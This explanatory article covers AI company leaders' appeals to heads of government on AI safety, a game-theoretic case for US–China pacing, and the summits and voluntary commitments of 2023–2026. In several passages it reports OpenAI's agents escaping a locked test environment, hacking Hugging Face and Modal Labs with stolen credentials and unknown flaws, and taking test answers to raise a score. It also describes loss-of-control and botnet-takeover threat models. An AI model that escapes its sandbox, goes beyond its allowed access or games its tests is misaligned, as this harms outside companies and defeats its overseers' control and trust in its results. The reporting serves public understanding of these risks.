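# AI company leaders' appeals to heads of government on AI safety, and the prospects for a US–China agreement

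## Why do AI company leaders take safety to heads of government?

Since 2023 the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have warned presidents and prime ministers about the technology they are building. In September 2026 some of them also asked the United States and China to coordinate how fast the most capable AI advances. Much of this happened on Saturday, 12 September. At 10 a.m. Washington time Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and that democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. An hour later Elon Musk quoted the essay on X and wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed at 12:30 p.m. That afternoon *Fortune* ran an interview in which Altman appealed to Donald Trump and Xi Jinping by name, saying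 they would share the Nobel Peace Prize if they could strike a deal on AI, as Ma (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction of Amodei's essay correct. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, put the whole sequence at nine hours. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay but did not address Trump or Xi.

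Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Amodei wants them to adopt pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI develops, without necessarily stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said explicitly that training and technical progress would continue, but with enough time for companies to make their models safe and for outsiders to confirm it.

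### The people and the dangers they describe

Altman and Amodei lead the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start it (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, co-founded Google DeepMind. He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026) and now chairs the lab and serves as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Musk runs SpaceX, whose AI arm, SpaceXAI, used to be the separate company xAI. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, disagrees with the other four. As he prepared to meet Trump, he still rejected a collective slowdown, arguing that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to go at whatever pace safe training requires (ABC News, *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House*, 2026).

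The main danger behind the September appeals is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They did it to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. The economic damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also points to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He believes it has drastically sped up progress since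 the summer and could move faster than people can understand the results.

A person with bad intentions can use a capable model to do harm, even if the model itself never rebels. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the three companies' chief executives warned Congress in June 2026 that AI was making biological weapons too easy to design. In April, Anthropic had revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

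Lab leaders also cite concentration of power, though they disagree about who might gain too much of it. Altman worries about the country that reaches superintelligence first. (Written as one word, superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability, while the two-word "Super Intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official name for all AI since September 2026.) Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, worry more about a small group of gatekeepers inside the United States, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Their concern weighs against a managed slowdown, since someone would need the authority to manage it.

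### What only a head of government can do

AI companies lobby like any other industry. They testify, write letters and press for bills, and they address people who can change one country's rules in one area. For example, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, asked a committee of the House of Representatives to help close loopholes in export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips abroad, and three chief executives wrote to Congress about biological weapons.

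Trump, President Emmanuel Macron of France and about a dozen technology executives attended a closed-door lunch at the Group of Seven summit in Évian-les-Bains in June 2026. Amodei and Hassabis asked there for a US-led coalition on AI rules, and Altman called for an international testing forum. No congressional committee could have granted either request. The lunch produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. In practice, appeals to heads of government overlap with lobbying of legislators, because the same companies do both, sometimes in the same room. For example, the White House invited the House speaker, Mike Johnson, to Trump's lunch with AI executives on 29 September.

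A head of government has four relevant powers, one of which is to direct several agencies at once. In Washington, the Commerce Department licenses chip exports, the Justice Department enforces competition law, and the intelligence agencies watch foreign labs. A president can trade a concession in one of these fields for a gain in another, which none of the agencies can do.

Governments also have the power to bind rivals to a joint agreement. If the frontier labs agreed among themselves to hold back their products, competition authorities might treat the agreement as a cartel. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver from the US government for this reason. Altman thinks OpenAI need not wait for a waiver before it acts on safety, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). Without a government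 behind them, companies can offer only voluntary commitments, which no law enforces, such as Anthropic's public promise to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Governments broker such promises too. Altman told *Vanity Fair* that Trump's AI accord with the companies was "much better than nothing", as quoted in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026).

Heads of government are also responsible for negotiating with other powers. Diplomats distinguish official talks between governments (Track 1) from unofficial talks between scientists, companies or former officials (Track 2). Unofficial talks that serving officials also attend are called Track 1.5. Altman can discuss testing standards with Chinese scientists, but only official talks can commit a state. After an official meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout, and the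 two may differ. It can even be unclear whether a meeting is taking place. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, expected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side in an AI dialogue with China in September 2026, but noted that a recent report denied it.

Last, a head of government can accept the political risk. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on optimism about AI, so a slowdown could make many voters poorer. Only someone with a national mandate can plausibly take the blame for that, or claim credit for the slowdown. Altman's talk of a Nobel Prize appeals to the desire for credit, and the Lowy Institute's *Trump’s Nobel dream could be a global AI safety net* argues that Trump's wish for the prize could be used to influence him, because it has swayed his decisions before.

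Another reason is that a president can act faster than a legislature. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. A US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and a lasting duty on companies needs an act of Congress. A president can reach a political understanding with Xi without either, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

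### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

In July 2026, employees of the frontier labs issued *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, arguing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. Anthropic had made a similar case in June, calling for a pause mechanism that would cover many labs at once. As researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai summarized the reasoning, a lab that halts alone falls behind its competitors without making the world safer.

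A simple game illustrates the argument. The United States and China each choose to pace or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China paces, the United States gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for the United States in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to China. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by pacing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it. If the other side paces with probability *p*, pacing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*),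 or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is better by exactly 1, however confident each side is that the other will pace.

The same table fits two companies, except that a government can change companies' payoffs, for instance by fining labs enough that racing is no longer worthwhile, while no authority can do the same to Washington and Beijing. This is why the lab leaders ask heads of government both to restrain companies at home and to settle terms with the other power. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, which in the table means choosing the row that contains the 0. Neither company refused outright. Anthropic had already committed on its own to admit outside evaluators, though Amodei's essay treats limits on the rate of progress as a separate step that needs the whole industry. Altman said a few days later that OpenAI would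 slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

Somebody who believes that a country racing alone might lose control of its own AI will value racing alone at less than 4, for example at 2. The other values stay the same.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States now does better to pace if China paces (3 against 2), but still does better to race if China races (1 against 0). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither side gains by switching alone: both pace, or both race. Which one the players reach depends on trust. Pacing is still worth 3*p*, but racing is worth only 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so pacing is better when *p* exceeds one half. If the two sides feared racing less, so that racing alone were worth 2.9, each would have to be about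 91% sure that the other would pace before pacing made sense. That confidence depends on whether each can detect cheating, which is a hard technical problem.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) develops this version of the game and calls it a trust dilemma. In the paper's example, a state believes it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence and a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. With those odds, if racing alone and keeping control is worth 4 in the game and losing control is worth a negative number *L*, the expected value of racing alone is 3.6 + 0.1*L*. That is less than 3, the value of pacing together, when *L* is below −6, and it falls to 2 when *L* is −16. Extinction is presumably worse than that. If the chance of losing control were 1%, *L* would have to be below −96 for pacing together to be worth more than racing alone.

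This simplification probably understates the case for pacing. The harm from an out-of-control AI would cross borders, so the country that paced would suffer too, and two countries racing may well be more likely to lose control than one. If racing together looked worse than letting the other side race alone, the 1 would fall below the 0, and pacing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

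When people argue over how dangerous AI is, they are also arguing over which game the US and China are playing. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Trump has called the prospect of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and declared "Whoever wins AI, wins!" For someone who believes both things, the payoff of 4 is unchanged and it makes sense to race. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. At that level of risk, the payoff is well below 4. Altman grants that each country fears the other getting superintelligence first, but he told *Fortune* that "neither of us should be taking loss-of-control risk" to win. An appeal to a head of government is thus partly an attempt to change that leader's estimate of the risk.

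Amodei's position is harder to place, because he also takes seriously the payoff of 0 for a country that slows down while the other cheats. He writes that the democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as their companies lead China's; beyond that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security. He therefore proposes a smaller slowdown, from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", which he argues would give up little strategic advantage and may add a good deal of safety. If he is right, a country that slows down while the other cheats loses less than it does in the game, and so needs less trust to begin.

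It is also possible that only the United States is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, American racing could push Beijing into a race it had not entered. The United States would then risk losing that race, or provoking a war that might turn nuclear, on top of losing control of the technology. On this view, Washington's estimate of *p* is too low, but acting on that estimate would make it accurate.

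The payoffs may not be symmetric, either. Both tables give each country a 3 for pacing together, but a pact that froze today's positions would leave the United States ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If China valued such a pact at less than 2, it would race even if it trusted the United States completely and took loss of control seriously. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade, to lower China's payoff from racing below its payoff from a fair agreement.

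## What did lab leaders and national leaders do together from 2023 to 2025?

The idea of an agreed limit on the pace of AI progress is older than the appeals of September 2026. In a May 2023 blog post, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested an agreement to limit how fast the most capable models improve, as Tech Newsday's *International agency urged to oversee safety of AI* reported. They also wanted an international authority to inspect AI projects, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Fortune (2023) reported another option from the post, a project run by major governments that existing AI efforts could join. Around that time, Altman and the heads of rival labs were having their first meetings about AI with presidents and prime ministers. By the end of 2025 they had held many more such meetings, but no government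 had put any of these ideas into practice.

### The first meetings, May 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met with four chief executives at the White House: Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and Alphabet. Nine senior officials joined them, including the commerce secretary and the national security adviser, and President Joe Biden "dropped by", according to the readout from the White House (2023).

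Government officials made most of the requests. They wanted the companies to be more open about their systems, let others evaluate them, and protect them from attackers. Biden also invited advice, telling the executives he hoped they could "educate us" about what would best protect society, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. The executives promised little beyond further talks, though several companies agreed to open their systems to public testing at that summer's DEF CON hacker convention, according to CFO Dive.

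In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* on 16 May, Altman (2023) proposed that the government consider requiring a license or registration to develop and release any model above a certain level of capability. He also asked policymakers to consider applying such licenses worldwide and to examine oversight by an intergovernmental body. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* later described a new licensing agency as his "number one" recommendation.

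Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei together on 24 May 2023. They discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The three executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million in initial funding. Sunak had announced the taskforce a month earlier, but the meeting probably helped it get access to models. In June he said that the three labs had promised early or priority access for safety research. On 26 May he and Pichai met separately and discussed opportunities for growth in the industry, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023).

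### Altman's tour

London was one stop on a four-week trip in May and June, during which Altman and his team visited 25 cities in 22 countries, according to OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023). In Europe he met Sunak, President Macron, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez of Spain and Chancellor Olaf Scholz of Germany (Manufacturing Business Technology's *OpenAI Boss 'Heartened' By AI Talks*). He also met Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India, President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea and President Isaac Herzog of Israel. He did not visit China, but he spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing, where he called for global cooperation on safety and more exchanges between Chinese and American researchers, according to Foreign Policy's *OpenAI’s CEO Goes on a Diplomatic Charm Offensive* (2023).

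Altman told students in Tokyo that he had set out skeptical that governments could soon cooperate to reduce existential risk, but was now "quite optimistic we can get it done", as Nussey and Bateman reported for Reuters. In its account of the trip, OpenAI said that leaders everywhere supported "exploring" a global framework for powerful future systems, though this committed them to little. OpenAI also said that the leaders wanted safety commitments from the labs, which several governments later sought.

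Some politicians thought Altman's tour was meant to distract from harms AI was already causing, such as invasions of privacy, according to *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators* (Newman, Miller and Hughes, 2023).

### The July 2023 commitments

On 21 July Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amodei attended, and Brockman represented OpenAI in Altman's absence, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden recalled that he and Harris had met most of the same people at the May meeting to stress their responsibility for safe products.

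OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the full text of the eight commitments. The most important for safety was red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outsiders test whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, hack computer systems, or copy itself. They also agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities, protect the weights (a model's trained parameters), and publish reports on what each major new model could do.

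These promises had large gaps. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt. No company promised to withhold a model that did badly in testing, and the text did not limit the size or speed of training. The lawyers Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023) concluded in *Biden administration secures commitment* that probably nobody could enforce the commitments directly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so breaking a published promise carried some legal risk, though this fell far short of a safety rule.

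Most people at the time saw the commitments as an interim measure. The companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues, and Biden said that managing the risk would take new laws. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)). Eight more companies joined in September 2023, when the administration called the commitments a "bridge to government action" (the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)). The accord Trump reached with AI companies in September 2026 was also voluntary.

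American officials had also consulted 20 other governments, not including China, about the July text, according to the copy of the official fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Biden went further on 30 October, when he signed an executive order on AI. At the signing, Harris spoke of a "moral, ethical, and societal duty" to protect the public (White House, *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment*, 2023). The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to hand over their red-teaming results. Companies still didn't need permission to train or release a model.

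### Bletchley, with China in the room

Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 representatives attended, according to the chair's statement from the UK government. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the text published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named "unintended issues of control" as one possible cause. The United States and China had therefore jointly acknowledged a risk close to loss of control nearly three years before Altman appealed to Trump and Xi.

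The signatories promised much less than that language might suggest. They resolved to study the risks together, develop national policies that could differ between countries, support a research network and meet again in 2024.

Company leaders had a larger role on the second day, when a smaller group discussed testing. Ten countries and the European Union took part, along with ten companies and labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. They agreed that new models should be assessed both before and after release, and that governments had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders assessed them. Governments would work with others that had "aligned interests", which helps explain the smaller guest list. From the first week of summit diplomacy, then, China was included in the broader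 talks, which did little, but not in those that dealt with actual models.

The chair's statement described the second day's result as an agreement on "state-led testing" before release. The session's own text is weaker. It sets no deadline, gives governments no power to demand a model, and leaves each country to act under its own laws. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said, "Voluntary commitments are good but will not be meaningful without more accountability." The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) includes his remark, along with Hassabis's and Amodei's endorsements of Britain's new AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce.

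### Seoul asks companies for thresholds

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Heads of government met by video on the first day, and ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, in which they called for AI that is safe, innovative and inclusive. They also agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. Ministers met in person on the second day, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement that they would work out when a model's risks become severe enough to need special safeguards. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

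Sixteen companies made the summit's most specific promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, defining the level of risk it considered intolerable and explaining how it would keep risk below that level. If no safeguard could do so, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

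This came closer than any other text of the period to a brake on development, and it filled a gap in the July 2023 commitments by tying test results to a decision. But each company set its own threshold, judged whether it had crossed it, and faced no penalty for getting either wrong. Zhipu's signature also didn't open a lasting channel to China. The US Commerce Department put the company on its export blacklist in January 2025, saying it had helped modernize China's military.

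### Paris and the break over safety

By the time of the Paris summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, the politics had changed. Trump had returned to office on 20 January and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. A week later, R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, set off a fall in American technology shares. Macron, who chaired the summit with Modi, had left the word "safety" out of its name, the AI Action Summit, and used it to advertise about €109 billion of investment in French AI.

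About 60 countries and international organizations signed the closing statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They supported wider access to AI, less market concentration and attention to AI's energy use. Safety appeared mainly as one item in a list of general principles. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused, apparently for different reasons. The British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security. Vice President JD Vance objected to the emphasis on caution, telling the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

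Amodei attended, and on the closing day he called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems with the combined abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and thought governments were moving too slowly. He wanted them to make companies be open about their safety plans and to deal with security risks and lost jobs. But his list began with the need for democracies to lead in AI and keep authoritarian states from using it to gain military dominance, and he did not ask for an agreement with Beijing.

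| Summit text | Who signed | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations | No | No | Yes |

Only the Bletchley Declaration, the earliest of these texts, has both American and Chinese signatures.

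### From licenses to data centers

Company leaders had adapted to the new administration before Paris. On 21 January 2025, Trump's first full day back in office, Altman stood beside him at the White House with the heads of Oracle and SoftBank to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. Altman then began another world tour, with stops in Tokyo, New Delhi, Dubai and Germany. *OpenAI's Sam Altman heads for another world tour as AI race tightens* (Rai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented the tour as part of a contest to dominate the technology.

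In May, Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing entitled "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential". Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied (Lima-Strong, 2025).

Altman had gone from recommending licenses to release powerful models, which are a form of prior approval, to calling prior approval a disaster. But the question was a leading one, and he had not turned against all regulation. At the same hearing he said that a risk-based approach made sense, and that standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, could be helpful though not necessary. His interest in American leadership was not new either, as he had spoken in his 2023 testimony of keeping the United States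 "in the lead on AI".

Altman's written statements show a similar change of emphasis. In 2023 he devoted several pages to safety practices and asked for international oversight. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, gave safety one short paragraph and argued that an American-led, democratic AI must prevail over an authoritarian one. He also proposed that OpenAI help foreign governments build data centers and that those governments invest in Stargate, so a visit to a head of government could now also have a commercial purpose.

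Altman explained his change of position by saying that he had learned more about how the world works and was "more afraid that it could go too far", as quoted in Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). He may have been sincere, but the party in power had also changed, DeepSeek had made Chinese competition look closer, and OpenAI now needed so much land and power, and so many permits, that only a friendly government could speed up the process. All of these favored the same change, so we cannot tell from his words alone which mattered most.

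The other lab leaders changed their positions less. In July 2023 Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory testing of powerful models and tighter control of the chip supply chain, and in 2025 he was still asking for rules and export controls. In June 2025 he publicly opposed a Republican plan to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Before the Bletchley summit, Hassabis had compared the risks of AI to climate change and called for international oversight. In February 2025 he co-signed a Google blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development, but he also kept suggesting an inspectorate like the IAEA.

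In public, however, the lab leaders mostly discussed money and electricity with Trump. In July 2025 Amodei joined him at a summit in Pittsburgh where companies announced about $90 billion of investment in energy and AI. In September Altman, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Nadella dined at the White House, where Trump asked how much each company would invest in the United States. Zuckerberg said at least $600 billion through 2028.

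### Which results came from the meetings?

The July 2023 commitments are the most clearly linked to an earlier meeting. All four companies from the May meeting took part, and the president connected the two events. The link is nearly as clear for the labs' promise of early access for Britain's taskforce, which came less than three weeks after their chief executives agreed in Downing Street to work with the taskforce.

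Governments did more than lab leaders to create the safety institutes. Britain had set up its taskforce before Sunak met the three executives, and the United States announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit. The companies' cooperation mattered because the institutes had no legal right to examine a model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. That November the American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had tested before its release. Participants at Bletchley had asked for this kind of work, so the summit seems to deserve a good part of the credit.

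Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their safety frameworks before the Seoul commitments, so the commitments cannot have prompted them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before any summit, though British officials were by then encouraging labs to publish their safety policies, as a minister later told the UK Parliament. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI released theirs in the first half of February 2025, around the deadline set at Seoul, which was the Paris summit. Without that deadline, some of them would probably have published later or not at all. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to have such frameworks.

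Nothing comparable happened at the international level. Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, but the public record does not show that lab leaders brought this about. The European Union's AI Act binds companies, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021, before any of these meetings. No binding international agreement limited how capable a model could become or how quickly.

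Governments obtained tests, reports and published policies, most of which at least one leading lab was already producing or willing to produce. Measures that could have stopped a company against its will, such as the license Altman proposed or an IAEA-style inspectorate, were not adopted, and by 2025 Altman had disowned the license. That does not prove that the lab leaders were insincere in 2023. Congress was never close to passing a licensing law. Four or five executives probably could not have created an international agency themselves, and their access to heads of government was not enough to get one started.

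Even the modest results depended on who held office. Biden's reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed its US counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies continued to test models.

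## What did lab leaders ask Trump and Xi for in 2026?

The lab leaders' requests changed quickly in 2026. In June Amodei wanted American testing rules and a coalition of democracies that would keep advanced chips from China. By September he and Altman were both urging Washington to seek an agreement with Beijing, and in November Altman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Most of these requests went to the US government or the industry. The clearest appeal to Xi himself came in Altman's interview with *Fortune*.

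### Amodei's testing agency

In 2025 Anthropic supported state laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He wrote that a few years earlier nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important risks. The long-hidden security flaws found by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had since convinced him that the danger to computer systems was real, and he thought biological dangers might soon follow.

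Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines may fly them. A qualified outsider would have to test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests, or it could authorize private testers and inspect their work. If a model did badly enough, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and to protect companies from political favoritism.

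This is close to the "prior approval" that Altman had called disastrous a year earlier. But the veto would apply when a company released a model, so a lab could still train new ones as fast as it liked.

In June, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies rather than a deal with Beijing. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny both to adversaries. He wrote that a country with powerful AI, facing one only three years behind, could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen, and he wanted democracies to have that advantage. Other countries, in principle including China, could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression.

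He also wrote that AI might one day be less like an airplane and more like nuclear material, and that governments might then need harsher measures. He thought it was too early to design them, but three months later he was asking for a slowdown.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published his own plan, "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age", in July. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Under Hassabis's plan, industry would fund the AI body, technical experts would do its work, and the US government would oversee it, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

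The body Hassabis proposed would review the most capable models before release. It could also slow the whole industry if necessary, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. Amodei's June plan included no such power, since it dealt with one model at a time. Such a body could probably update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law, but the companies it oversees would fund it.

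### The employees' statement of 28 July

Two weeks later, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked only that the US government back an international effort to create the technical and institutional tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Society "may need the option to buy time", they wrote, and today nobody has the means to slow all the leading developers together.

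The request covers only "automated AI development", meaning AI that builds AI. The signatories called for an international effort but did not name China. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did name it when he explained why he had signed. He thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and that other countries could join them. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His comments appear in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz.

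The statement had 1,134 signatures when it came out, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It had 1,224 a day later and eventually reached 1,386. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed. The other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

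Support varied between companies in an early count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Trask took the staff totals from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About half the signatures in this count came from Anthropic. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's company was conspicuously missing, which made Musk's statement in September that "Dario is right" more surprising.

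OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The company also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic linked its support to its June research on recursive self-improvement. According to that research, Claude already wrote most of the code Anthropic added to its own systems.

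The signatories did not all want the same thing. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague promised to fight to keep any pause from lasting forever. Mowshowitz thinks the careful wording let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the same wording hid the danger from readers. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want the ability to slow down, but weak evidence that they wanted a slowdown in July.

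The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. In the statement, the signatories addressed this by saying the tools should be international, but they did not explain why Beijing would agree to use them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later made the request more concrete by recommending that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them.

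### Hugging Face and a resignation

Only days before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's live systems and take the answers to the test.

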